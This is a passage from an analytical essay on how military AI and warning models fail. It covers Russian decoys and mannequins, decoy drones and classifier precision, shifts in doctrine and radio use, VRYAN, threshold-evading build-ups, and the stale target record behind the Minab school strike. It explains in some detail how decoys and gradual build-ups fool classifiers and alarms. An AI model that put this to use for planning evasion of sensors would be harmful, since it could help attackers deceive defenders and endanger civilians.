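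Making the model more tolerant of odd paint also makes it flag more civilian trucks, which use the same roads as the Russian ones. De Cubber's example is that a detector trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses.

### Painted bombers and mannequins

At Engels-2, Russia also painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac, one of them close to a real Tu-95 covered in tyres. The War Zone infers that the outlines were meant to draw missiles away from the aircraft. If both the tyres and the outlines worked, a missile would hit a painted outline instead of the bomber.

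More elaborate Russian decoys appeared on roads in occupied Ukraine in November 2026. The Moscow Times' *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* (2026) describes photographs of pickup trucks carrying mannequins in helmets and camouflage beside mock machine guns. The trucks imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. Other mannequins stood in small shelters and dugouts along the highways.

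The link to AI comes from Exilenova+, a Ukrainian monitoring channel, which described the use of mannequins as "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones", as quoted in Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026). A Russian military channel that published the photographs said it was still hard to tell how effective the mannequins were. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) likewise found no reliable data on this.

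The dummies would make sense even if Ukraine had no AI. Militarnyi reports that Ukrainian drones struck real fire teams in May, so a convincing fake could draw a strike away from a real team whether a person or a program picked the target. Geekweek Interia's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* (2026) says the dummies are also meant to waste ammunition. They show that Russia expects someone or something to mistake them for soldiers, which is weak evidence about the quality of Ukrainian software.

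### Decoy drones among armed ones

Decoy drones are the best documented of these deceptions. Russia planned them in late 2022 under the name Operation False Target, which the Associated Press used as the title of its November 2024 investigation. At the time of the investigation, a factory at Alabuga, in central Russia, was making about 40 unarmed drones a day and around 10 armed ones. Some of the decoys carried rags or foam in place of a warhead. On radar, the decoys looked the same as the armed Shahed, an Iranian-designed propeller drone that usually carries 50 kilograms of explosives. "For us, it's just a point on the radar," said Colonel Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, adding that it showed only speed, direction and altitude. A Ukrainian sharpshooter told the agency that his unit learned whether a drone was armed only after shooting it down.

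The share of decoys among Russian drones has changed several times. It was more than half in November 2024. In February 2025, Ihnat estimated it at half, according to Romanenko's *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (2025). Ihnat later put it at 40%, as reported in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) gives 30 to 40% for May 2026.

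The evidence that the decoys work concerns radar and the people who use it. It includes no precision figure for a trained classifier, but an invented one shows what such a figure would mean. Suppose that a raid consists of 100 armed drones and 100 decoys, and that a classifier flags 90 of the armed drones and 80 of the decoys:

precision = 90 / (90 + 80) = 53%

Recall is still 90%, so a test report that gave only recall would show nothing wrong. Flagging every drone without a classifier would give 50% precision and 100% recall. Compared with that, the classifier gains three points of precision but lets 10 armed drones pass as harmless.

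The attacker also controls the proportion of decoys in a raid. With the same classifier, precision rises to 63% if decoys make up 40% of the raid and falls to 22% if they make up 80%, which was their share of Alabuga's output in 2024.

Counting decoys among an air force's successes also makes its defence look more effective than it is. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* calculates that hits in that month amounted to 17% of all Shahed-type drones launched, but 28% of those built to strike.

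### What a decoy costs the defender

A Gerbera, a common Russian decoy, costs $2,000 to $3,000, while a Shahed costs $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) puts the decoys at below $10,000, a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars, and the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $2,500.

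If a decoy costs $2,500, the 80 decoys that the classifier flagged cost Russia $200,000. Shooting them down with million-dollar missiles would cost $80 million, or 400 times as much. Shooting them down with Stings would cost $200,000 if every one hit, the same as the decoys. The decoy's cost advantage therefore depends mainly on which weapon the defender uses. Jamming also stops many drones, and it uses up no interceptors.

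The same figures show when it pays to leave unflagged drones alone. Let c be the cost of an interceptor and D the average damage from an armed drone that nobody engages. If every interceptor hits, shooting at all 200 drones costs 200c. Shooting only at the flagged ones costs 170c + 10D. The second policy is cheaper only if

D < 3c

With a $2,500 interceptor, ignoring some drones would make financial sense only if the average damage were below $7,500, and a single hit on an apartment building costs far more than that, even without counting deaths. With a million-dollar missile, the limit is $3 million, so ignoring some drones could make financial sense. A better classifier changes the result less than one might expect. If it flagged 95 armed drones and only 20 decoys, the limit would be 17 times the interceptor's price, or $42,500 for the cheaper interceptor.

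These calculations assume that a decoy does no harm if left alone. That is not always true, so "decoy" is a poor label for a class of drones that a model is supposed to let through. The Associated Press reports that some decoys carry cameras that locate Ukraine's air defences, and Online.UA's *The Air Force revealed the specifics of the Russian drone attacks* warns that Gerberas may contain explosives.

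A weak classifier is more useful when interceptors run short. If the defender has 170 interceptors for the 200 drones and picks targets at random, about 15 armed drones go unengaged. Following the classifier reduces this to 10. It makes sense for the defender to use the classifier to decide which drones to shoot at first, and with what, while still trying to stop them all.

### Retraining, more sensors and human checks

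Defenders can learn to recognise known decoys. Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, accepts that a system trained on confirmed examples will label a fake signature it already knows, so a decoy may work only when it is new. His concession is somewhat more credible because he founded a company that develops decoys. He also says that the effect of deception on automated classifiers is his proposal and not something he observed. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, similarly said in The War Zone that an adversary's algorithms would immediately discount an inflatable F-35, and that a good decoy has to imitate a real aircraft's signature and its daily pattern of activity.

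CSIS states that AI-powered software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. This is one of the study's key findings, but it gives no detection rate, and many of the people interviewed make or use the software. The study also says that the models need continuous updates from the battlefield to stay accurate, and it lists camouflaged targets among the things that current AI has difficulty tracking. These statements suggest that the software can detect some disguised targets, but they don't show how many.

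A model can learn to tell decoys from real targets only if the sensor records a difference between them and someone has confirmed which examples are real. Ukraine is well placed to check drones, because many of them come down on its own territory. Its strike units find it harder to check trucks and mannequins far behind Russian lines, where the last seconds of video from the attacking drone may be the only record.

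The difference between decoys and armed drones can also appear or vanish when the attacker changes equipment. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Russia launched more than 1,900 drones in the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, of which 1,126 were jet-powered Shaheds. These fly much faster than the propeller drones that the decoys imitate, and speed is one of the few things radar shows. A fast track was therefore probably armed, though this clue will last only until Russia builds a fast decoy. If decoys still made up 35% of all launches, they accounted for about 85% of the slower drones that week. A classifier calibrated on the raids of early 2025, when half the drones were decoys, would have greatly overestimated the probability that a slow drone was armed. It would also have had no examples of the fast drones, of which Ukraine stopped 77%, compared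 with 91% of the slower types.

Several sensors are harder to fool than one, but the gain depends on how the defender combines them. Suppose an ordinary camera finds 30% of striped trucks, a thermal camera finds 80%, and they fail independently. Reporting a truck when either camera detects one finds 86% of them (1 − 0.7 × 0.2), but produces roughly as many false alarms as the two cameras combined. Against decoys, the defender needs the opposite rule, which accepts only what both sensors flag. If a second sensor flags 90% of armed drones and 30% of decoys, this rule leaves 81 armed drones and 24 decoys flagged from the original raid. Precision rises from 53% to 77%, but the number of armed drones that pass as harmless almost doubles, from 10 to 19.

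The assumption of independence is optimistic when an opponent chooses the disguise, because a decoy can imitate more than one kind of signal. Imitating several should make the decoy more expensive, however, which reduces the cost advantage that made decoys attractive. In these cases, the best evidence for using several sensors is Defense Express's remark about thermal cameras, which is plausible for paint but is not a test result. For the radar decoys, the Ukrainian sharpshooter's account counts against that argument, because he could not see what a drone carried even from close by.

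People see through some disguises immediately. Humphreys told RFE/RL that "a human can easily detect the disguise" on a striped truck, and anyone watching the traffic circle would have spotted a grinning man behind a fir tree. But operators can correct the software only on what they see. An operator who looks at every flagged object can reject a mannequin but may never look at a striped truck that the software missed. This is especially likely when one operator supervises several drones and selects from objects the software has flagged, as RFE/RL says the US-made Hornet drone may allow. Such checks therefore protect precision much better than recall. They protect neither against a radar decoy, because the operator sees the same point on the screen that the software processes.

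## What do models miss when forces, doctrine and communications habits change?

An army can cause a warning model to fail without meaning to. When it runs short of tanks, reorganises its infantry or replaces its radios, the signs that used to precede its attacks may disappear while the attacks continue. Russia's army has gone through all three changes since 2022. Nobody has published accuracy figures for a warning model before and after them, so the size of the loss in accuracy is unknown. But there is good evidence of what changed, and we can infer which errors to expect from how such models work.

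### Inferring intent from proxies

Because sensors cannot record intentions, analysts and models estimate them from proxies, which are observable signs that have tended to accompany them. Common proxies are the types of unit in an area, the spacing of vehicles on a march, the volume of radio traffic, the movement of fuel and ammunition, and the size and timing of exercises. A Ukrainian intercept unit described in the Los Angeles Times' *Detecting Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’* (2024) looks for new equipment, ammunition and especially infantry as signs of a coming attack.

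The evidential weight of a proxy is a ratio that multiplies the odds of an attack, as a detection multiplied the odds of a target in the first section's example:

likelihood ratio = p(sign | attack) / p(sign | no attack)

Suppose armour gathered before 80% of past attacks and in 5% of the weeks without an attack. Seeing armour then multiplies the odds of an attack by 16, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If the chance of an attack in a given week is 20%, seeing no armour that week lowers it to 5%.

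Suppose the enemy switches to infantry attacks and gathers armour before only 10% of its attacks. The absence of armour should then multiply the odds of an attack by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which leaves the chance at 19%. A model that still uses the old ratios gives 5%, and it makes this error in quiet weeks, when nobody has much reason to question it.

Adding more proxies can make this worse. If fuel trucks and radio traffic had the same ratios as armour, and the model treated all three as independent, the absence of all three would lower its estimate to 0.2%. The true chance after the change would still be at least 17%. The three signs tend to vanish together because they come from one way of fighting, in which armoured formations need fuel and coordination. A trained model may not multiply ratios explicitly, but the weights it learns from past weeks have a similar effect.

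### From armoured formations to groups of two to five

Early in the invasion of Ukraine, Russia tried to fight with uniform battalion tactical groups, which combined infantry, armour and artillery. When formations are standard, a model can use a few vehicles of one kind to predict what else is probably nearby. *Meatgrinder*, a study by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that by 2023 Russia had divided its infantry into line, assault, specialised and "disposable" troops and was mixing them to suit each task. After that change, a model could predict much less about the rest of the force from a few vehicles.

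Russia's disposable infantry skirmished continuously, either to draw fire that revealed Ukrainian positions or to find weak points for others to assault. Skirmishes that happen every day are almost as common before a quiet day as before an assault, so their likelihood ratio as a warning of an assault is close to 1. The presence of tanks also came to mean something different, because Russia now rarely used them to attempt a breakthrough and mostly had them fire in support of other troops.

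Only some of this was deliberate reform. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, describes Russian leaders revising earlier decisions on force structure and trying small-unit tactics and specialised assault detachments during the second year. But RUSI attributes the shift from 152-millimetre howitzers to 120-millimetre mortars to the supply of ammunition and barrels. A model that located the main effort by detecting heavy howitzers would have become less reliable because of a shortage, without any Russian attempt at deception.

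By 2025 Russian assaults usually began with infiltration. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, reports that soldiers approached in groups of two to five, under thermal sheeting, while a command post watched them by drone and guided them by radio. They gradually gathered near Ukrainian positions. When the weather was bad and Ukrainian surveillance was weak, larger groups followed on buggies, motorbikes and sometimes armoured vehicles. Forces News' *Masquerade warfare and barefoot infantry* describes two- and three-man teams at Pokrovsk and reports that mechanised assaults had become rare because of Ukrainian drones and dwindling stocks of Russian armour.

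A vehicle detector will miss a force that assembles on foot. Counting people helps only if the system adds up the counts over several days. Suppose an alarm sounds when sensors detect 30 soldiers crossing into an area in one day. If 100 soldiers arrive in groups of four, spread evenly over ten days, the daily count averages 10, and the alarm does not sound even if the sensors detect every soldier.

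Before these attacks, Russia systematically sought out and struck Ukrainian drone crews, radars and electronic warfare positions. The loss of a defender's sensors is therefore a new warning sign, but it also leaves the defender with less data to run a warning model on.

Retraining only on the new pattern would also be risky, because Russia still sends armour on occasion and could rebuild its stocks. Watling cautions that NATO forces preparing to fight Russia in 2028 should not assume that Ukrainian practice of 2025 suits them, and the same caution applies to Ukrainian data. The introduction to RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* finds substantial changes in the composition of forces, equipment and tactics in each of the first three years.

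### Radio traffic did not simply become more disciplined

RUSI's *Russian Comms in Ukraine* describes how poor radio communications in early 2022 drove Russian troops to makeshift solutions, some unencrypted. Ukraine responded by developing AI software to recognise and translate the speech of Russian soldiers and pilots, according to Wagstaff's *New Model Army* (2023).

Russian headquarters became harder to intercept before smaller units did. RUSI reports that after Ukrainian rockets destroyed command posts in July 2022, Russia moved its major headquarters out of range and connected them through the Ukrainian civil telephone network and field cables. Units from battalion level down still relied largely on unencrypted analogue radios in 2023 because they lacked trained signallers. Ukrainian antennas could therefore intercept plenty of traffic from small units but less from the headquarters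 that planned operations. A model that measured only the volume of traffic could show little change even though the best evidence of Russian intent had become scarcer.

Russian units then replaced some of their radio links with satellite internet. They used smuggled Starlink terminals, made by the American company SpaceX, for drone video and artillery correction. By 2025 Ukrainian drone operators were finding the terminals at almost every Russian position along the front, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian-language news site Holod. In early February 2026, SpaceX blocked the terminals that Ukraine had not approved, and one Russian soldier complained of being left with "radios, cables and pigeons".

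A Ukrainian drone operator told Politico that Russian artillery and mortar fire dropped sharply the same day and that coordination between units got worse. Within a week or so, Ukraine had retaken about 200 square kilometres. If Russian units did return to their radios, a model trained to associate more radio traffic with more offensive activity would have predicted more attacks just as Russia's ability to attack fell. The units may instead have used their radios less, since The Insider's *No connection* predicted that the army would lay cables and install telephone lines. Either way, the change resulted from a company's decision about its customers, which records of past Russian operations would not have helped a model predict.

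The scale of the effect is uncertain. Russia's defence ministry denied that its command system had suffered. Wickham, Nardelli and Krasnolutska report in *Russia's front-line communications hit by curbs to Starlink, Telegram* that Russia also restricted the messaging app Telegram on 10 February, so later changes had at least two possible causes.

### Speech tools and code words

Primer's *A New Era of Warfare* (2022) describes a public test of pre-ChatGPT language models under these changes. The American company ran its software on intercepted Russian radio early in the war in Ukraine. The software removed noise, transcribed the Russian, translated it into English, and then picked out orders, people, places and weapons. Errors accumulate across these steps. If transcription, translation and weapon detection each preserve 90% of weapon mentions, and their errors are independent, only 73% reach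 the analyst.

Primer had trained its weapons classifier the year before, during an earlier crisis in eastern Ukraine. Many more types of equipment had since arrived, and the classifier did not recognise "Helis" as helicopters. The location tool missed map coordinates, which artillery units use constantly, because its training data contained no tactical radio traffic. The summariser performed poorly when speakers kept repeating their own names. Primer gives no error rates, and its article promotes its retraining tools. Still, a vendor has little reason to invent faults in its own product, and one would expect these faults in software trained on more formal text.

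Slang such as "Helis" is a covariate shift that labelled examples soon fix. Code words are harder to handle. In the Los Angeles Times account, a Russian order in early 2024 to "brew five Chinese tea bags on 38 orange" meant preparing five Chinese-made shells and firing them at a particular Ukrainian position. Mortars were "cucumbers" and grenade launchers were "carrots". A perfect transcription and translation of such an order can still miss its meaning, because the correct label for "cucumber" has changed from vegetable to weapon. Context may be enough for a newer language model to detect that the speakers aren't talking about food, but the words alone don't reveal which position is "38 orange".

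The unit's analysts worked that out by noting where the Russians said they would fire and then checking where the shells landed. This gave them independent ground truth, but decoding the orders took months, even with specialised software. The Russians could presumably issue a new list of locations much faster, and every decoded point on the Ukrainian map would then be wrong.

Once someone has worked out what a code word means, a plain list is a better place to store the meaning than a neural network, because an analyst can correct an entry in seconds without retraining anything. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, similarly argues that older, rule-based expert systems still have a role. It also recommends that analysts learn the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate its mistakes.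 An analyst who knew that Primer's location tool had not been trained on map coordinates would know to search for them by hand.

### The fake call at Kotlyne

On the night of 5 January 2025, a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk needed to know who held a trench at Kotlyne that its men were due to occupy the next day. Maurin, who was on duty at the post, knew that the Russians were listening to the radio. He made a call in which he pretended to be in the trench and asked for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two people leaving a bunker with a third, who was unarmed and apparently a prisoner. The two began to check the trench.

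The call deceived people, and Maurin's account involves no model on the Russian side. He is the only source for the account. The patrol could have been a coincidence, though the timing makes that unlikely. He says his side later used the same trick to pretend to hold ground while evacuating survivors from elsewhere.

The deception worked because the Russians had good reason to trust what they overheard. Soldiers who call for help usually need it, so an intercepted call is normally strong evidence that someone is there. Speech software would not have protected the Russians, since the words, the language and the radio all matched those of a real call.

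Checking protected the Russians from believing the call, but it gave away their position. The Ukrainians who watched where shells landed could verify what they heard without revealing anything. The Russians could also have ignored the call, but a listener who ignores every suspicious call will ignore some real ones. Occasional deception therefore reduces the value of the whole channel, including the genuine messages on it.

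Machines can also act on false messages. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer describes posing as the operators of Russian drones to send the drones false commands. This attack exploits the drone's control link and does not require a trained model to make an error.

### VRYAN and other strategic warnings

Strategic warning, the attempt to foresee a war rather than a local attack, has far fewer past cases to learn from. The Soviet Union tried to automate it. Its intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to look for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, as Fischer (1997) recounts in *A Cold War Conundrum*. By then the KGB had a computer program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of what is public about the program comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's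 Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board in the US, later declassified in part.

About 200 KGB employees kept VRYAN's data up to date. The program had more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to the review quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. It assigned the combined economic, military and political power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. The Soviet score was 45 by 1984. VRYAN's experts considered 70 a desirable margin and 60 a safe one, and thought the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior below 40.

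VRYAN used American superiority as a proxy for American intent because its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead. But a power ratio can change for reasons unrelated to any plan to attack, such as an American economic boom, which VRYAN would have counted as a growing threat of war. The American value was fixed at 100, so if American power had grown by a ninth and Soviet power had not changed, a Soviet score of 50 would have fallen to 45.

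The weights reportedly reflected the factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War, which was a poor guide to whether a government would start a nuclear war. From this description, VRYAN appears to have been an index that specialists weighted by hand rather than a model trained on examples. Training would not have solved the main problem, which was that nobody could test whether 40 was the right threshold. No country had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival.

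The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board writes that VRYAN's influence on the Politburo's thinking is not clear, and finds no evidence that the Politburo based contingency plans on it. However, a partly redacted passage refers to a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. The board also suspects that a numerical model appealed to Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers.

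Human reporting had a different fault. Jones explains in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that Soviet officers abroad had to report alarming information about a Western strike even when they doubted it. Moscow therefore received more signs of war because it asked for them, and any model that counted these reports would partly have measured that demand. The board lists economic and military statistics among VRYAN's inputs but does not establish that the model used these reports.

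American analysts made the opposite mistake, with no model involved. Two estimates in 1984 confidently dismissed Soviet fears of attack as propaganda, and the board concluded that their authors had explained away contrary evidence. It recommended comparing the possible interpretations by how likely each was and by how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In the simplest case, a precaution that costs c and would prevent a loss L is worth taking when

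p × L > c

where p is the probability of the threat. If the precaution costs a hundredth of the loss, a 1% chance is enough. A model for such decisions must be well calibrated at low probabilities, where there are very few cases to check it against.

Statistical systems such as ViEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecast deaths in armed conflict largely from past violence and slowly changing features of each country, such as its political institutions. These inputs help predict whether a current war will continue, but they contain little that could distinguish Ukraine in February 2022 from Ukraine a few months earlier, when a low-level war was already under way in the east. The US government based its public warnings of an invasion on intelligence about Russian troops and plans, which such systems do not receive.

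The surprise of 7 October 2023 was mainly a failure of human judgement. The Israeli military's own inquiry, presented in February 2025, blamed a long-held belief that Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. Hamas had stayed out of two recent rounds of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, another Gaza group, which seemed to support the belief. Israeli intelligence had also obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack but considered it unrealistic. The night before the attack, officers noticed unusual signs, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, but found innocent explanations for them. The findings do not identify a predictive model that failed, but a model trained on the same history and labels would probably also have treated Hamas's restraint as a sign of safety.

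### A build-up too slow for the alarm

Some warning systems flag unusually high activity without estimating intent. Many compare current activity with a moving baseline, such as the average of the previous 12 weeks, so that they adapt as conditions change. A steady build-up also raises the baseline, so these systems can fail to flag it.

Suppose that an alarm sounds when activity is 50% above the mean of the previous 12 weeks. After a stable period, activity begins to grow by 5% a week. The mean rises along with it. For a weekly growth rate g, the ratio of current activity to the trailing mean settles at

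12g / (1 − (1 + g)⁻¹²)

which for g = 0.05 is 1.35. Activity stays about 35% above the baseline, and the alarm never sounds. After 26 weeks, activity is 3.6 times its starting level.

| Weeks of growth | Activity (start = 1) | Above the starting level | Above the 12-week mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.48 | 48% | 31% |
| 9 | 1.55 | 55% | 33% |
| 12 | 1.80 | 80% | 35% |
| 26 | 3.56 | 256% | 35% |

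An alarm with the same 50% threshold but a baseline fixed at the starting level would sound in week 9.

Real activity fluctuates, and a single week 11% above the trend would set off the moving alarm. But the next week would probably be normal, and an analyst could reasonably dismiss the alarm as noise. An opponent who knew the rule could also stay just below the threshold indefinitely by increasing activity 6.8% a week, which would multiply it by about 5.5 in half a year.

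A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Suppose a force permanently moves a brigade into a garrison, raising routine activity there by 60%. The moving alarm sounds for two weeks, then stops as the mean catches up. The fixed alarm sounds every week while the brigade remains, producing 52 alarms in the first year for one change that analysts already know about. They will soon ignore the alarm or reset the baseline, and resetting it whenever the alarms become annoying turns it into a moving baseline.

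Running both alarms avoids some of these problems. When only the fixed alarm is sounding, activity has either grown slowly or settled at a new normal level, and analysts need to find out which. They can't tell from the activity count, but other evidence might show it, such as whether the extra troops have brought their families or field hospitals.

Military exercises present the same problem on a larger scale. Manson told Bateman that a Chinese exercise around Taiwan might one day be cover for an invasion, that the United States would find the moment very hard to recognise, and that AI might help by finding predictive patterns. AI could compare an exercise with earlier ones in more detail than an analyst has time for. But its training data would contain many exercises and no invasion of Taiwan, so it could learn what is unusual for an exercise without learning what an invasion looks like.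 If each exercise were somewhat larger than the last, a model that kept updating its baseline for a normal exercise would flag less and less as unusual.

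## What happens when the data behind a model goes stale, disappears or is falsified?

A model can be wrong about an enemy that has not changed if its data are outdated, missing or falsified. The gravest recent case involving outdated data is the American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. US target data still listed the building as part of a naval base, about ten years after a wall was built between them. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation blame the outdated data. Some also blame staff who relied too heavily on AI tools, but no public evidence establishes that a model caused the error.

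### What flows into Maven

The reporter Katrina Manson counts more than 179 data feeds into the Maven Smart System, according to GZERO Media (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, gives more than 150. Neither source lists the feeds, but The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* mentions surveillance, logistics, sensors and intelligence. Such systems can draw on military sensors, databases of known targets, commercial satellite images, position reports from ship and aircraft transponders, and open sources such as maps and social media.

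The software combines these feeds into one picture. An image may show a building, while a database record supplies the building's category. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders generating target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and ranking them by importance. A better ranking model will not correct a record that has the wrong category.

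| Feed | How it can fail | What users may then see |
|---|---|---|
| Target database | Nobody updates a record | A school listed as a base |
| Military sensors | The enemy destroys or jams a sensor | An area that looks empty but is not |
| Commercial images | The supplier delays, withholds or reprocesses them | An old picture, or one that the model misreads |
| Transponders | A crew switches one off, or someone sends false positions | A ship missing or in the wrong place |
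| Open sources | Someone posts false or recycled material | An event that did not happen |

A supplier can also disrupt a model by improving the data it provides. In January 2022, the European Space Agency began adding 1,000 to each pixel value in its Sentinel-2 satellite images to preserve detail in very dark areas. Users had previously divided the pixel value by 10,000 to get the share of light a surface reflects. Software that still did so would read a surface reflecting 5% as one reflecting 15%. A person might not notice the change, since image viewers usually adjust contrast automatically, but a model trained on the old values would receive inputs unlike those in its training data.

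The agency announced that change, and subtracting 1,000 reverses it. Sentinel-2's pixels are too coarse for finding vehicles, but suppliers of sharper images also change their processing and satellites. If they don't tell the model's owner, the first sign may be a drop in performance that nobody can explain.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building in Minab was originally part of a base used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that the building was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post dates the dividing wall to 2015. The school also had a "years-long online presence", according to *When Intelligence Fails*,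 Just Security's legal analysis of the strike.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains the American target database. Every location has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for Minab was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea.

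The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that one analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but that nobody had linked this tool to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years without updating its record. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked for an explanation by mid-August.

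The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that its automated replacement is years behind schedule and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

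Before the war, planners fed the school's uncorrected record into Maven with those of other potential targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. The platform staff use to develop targets contained alerts to recheck old information. Sources cited by Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* say that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency". Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays CNN's reporting that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old and that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. This order made sense for finding missile launchers, which move, but it left fixed sites such as Minab largely unverified.

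Two other checks might have caught the error. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, which had shrunk from ten people to one, did not review the site. The officials who described the investigation said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. The other check, target vetting, is an optional procedure for checking the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. It is not publicly known whether anyone used it for Minab, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

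Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to the Bloomberg investigation, while Just Security counts three. Death tolls also differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Its June report estimated nearly 200 dead, including 120 children. Iranian officials first gave a total of at least 175, and state media later counted 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International could not independently corroborate the number (*Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026).

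### Did AI cause the strike?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon investigation were telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. For reasons that remain unclear, these staff expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

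These accounts are compatible. The record was wrong before Maven received it, and people who thought the software would catch such errors had less reason to look for them. But over-reliance by staff differs from an error by a model, and a force without Maven might still have struck the school. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the Minab facility had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. A similar error occurred long before Maven, in 1999, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

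Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which works with Maven. The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows that Claude classified the school as military.

The account of staff who expected a warning is harder to reconcile with that of commanders who reportedly ignored warnings. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the target-development platform and not in Maven, or if different people saw them. The official findings might settle this, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections. Until the report is released,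 most of the inside account comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

### What a model inherits from a database

A stale record is a concept shift for a model that reads the database. The record of a naval facility in Minab stayed the same while the right answer changed from base to school. More testing on other records would not have revealed the change.

A model that processed images of the site would have had a better chance of identifying the school, but newer images alone may not have been enough. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. An image from 2019 should already have shown a school, because bright walls and play markings are visible in one from 2018. If the report is right, the label was more out of date than the image, and a person or system would have had to compare the two to catch the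 error.

How quickly a database goes out of date depends on how often sites change use. If a share c of the sites changes each year and nobody updates the records, the share of wrong records after t years is

1 − (1 − c)ᵗ

If 1% of records go out of date each year, 9.6% will be out of date after ten years, or 96 in a list of 1,000. A perfect annual review would keep the share at 1% or less. The real rate for Iran is not public, and the reviews at Minab were far from perfect. The Decoder reports a similar problem in Syria, where target data in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

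Combining many feeds can make a wrong record look better supported than it is. Just Security argues that if Maven used old target codes without verifying them, it may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence". This can happen when several sources copy the same record. Suppose a record multiplies the odds that a site is military by nine, which raises an even chance to 90%. A briefing, a map layer and a target list all take their category from that record. A model that treats the three as independent evidence multiplies the odds by nine three times and arrives at 99.9%, although the second and third add no information.

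Stale records can also corrupt the test. If evaluators take their correct answers from the same database, they will penalize a model for correctly identifying the school at Minab and credit it for repeating the old category. Evaluators need ground truth from another source, such as recent images that analysts examine without seeing the existing label.

Some targeting experts in The Decoder's account suggest that an automated comparison with public maps could help. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are civilian sites, and the comparison catches 8 of them but also flags 5% of the real military sites. Analysts would have to examine about 58 sites instead of all 1,000 to find the 8, but the other 2 would stay on the list. An opponent could also mark a headquarters as a school on an open map, so a mismatch should prompt a person to check the site rather than automatically remove it from the list.

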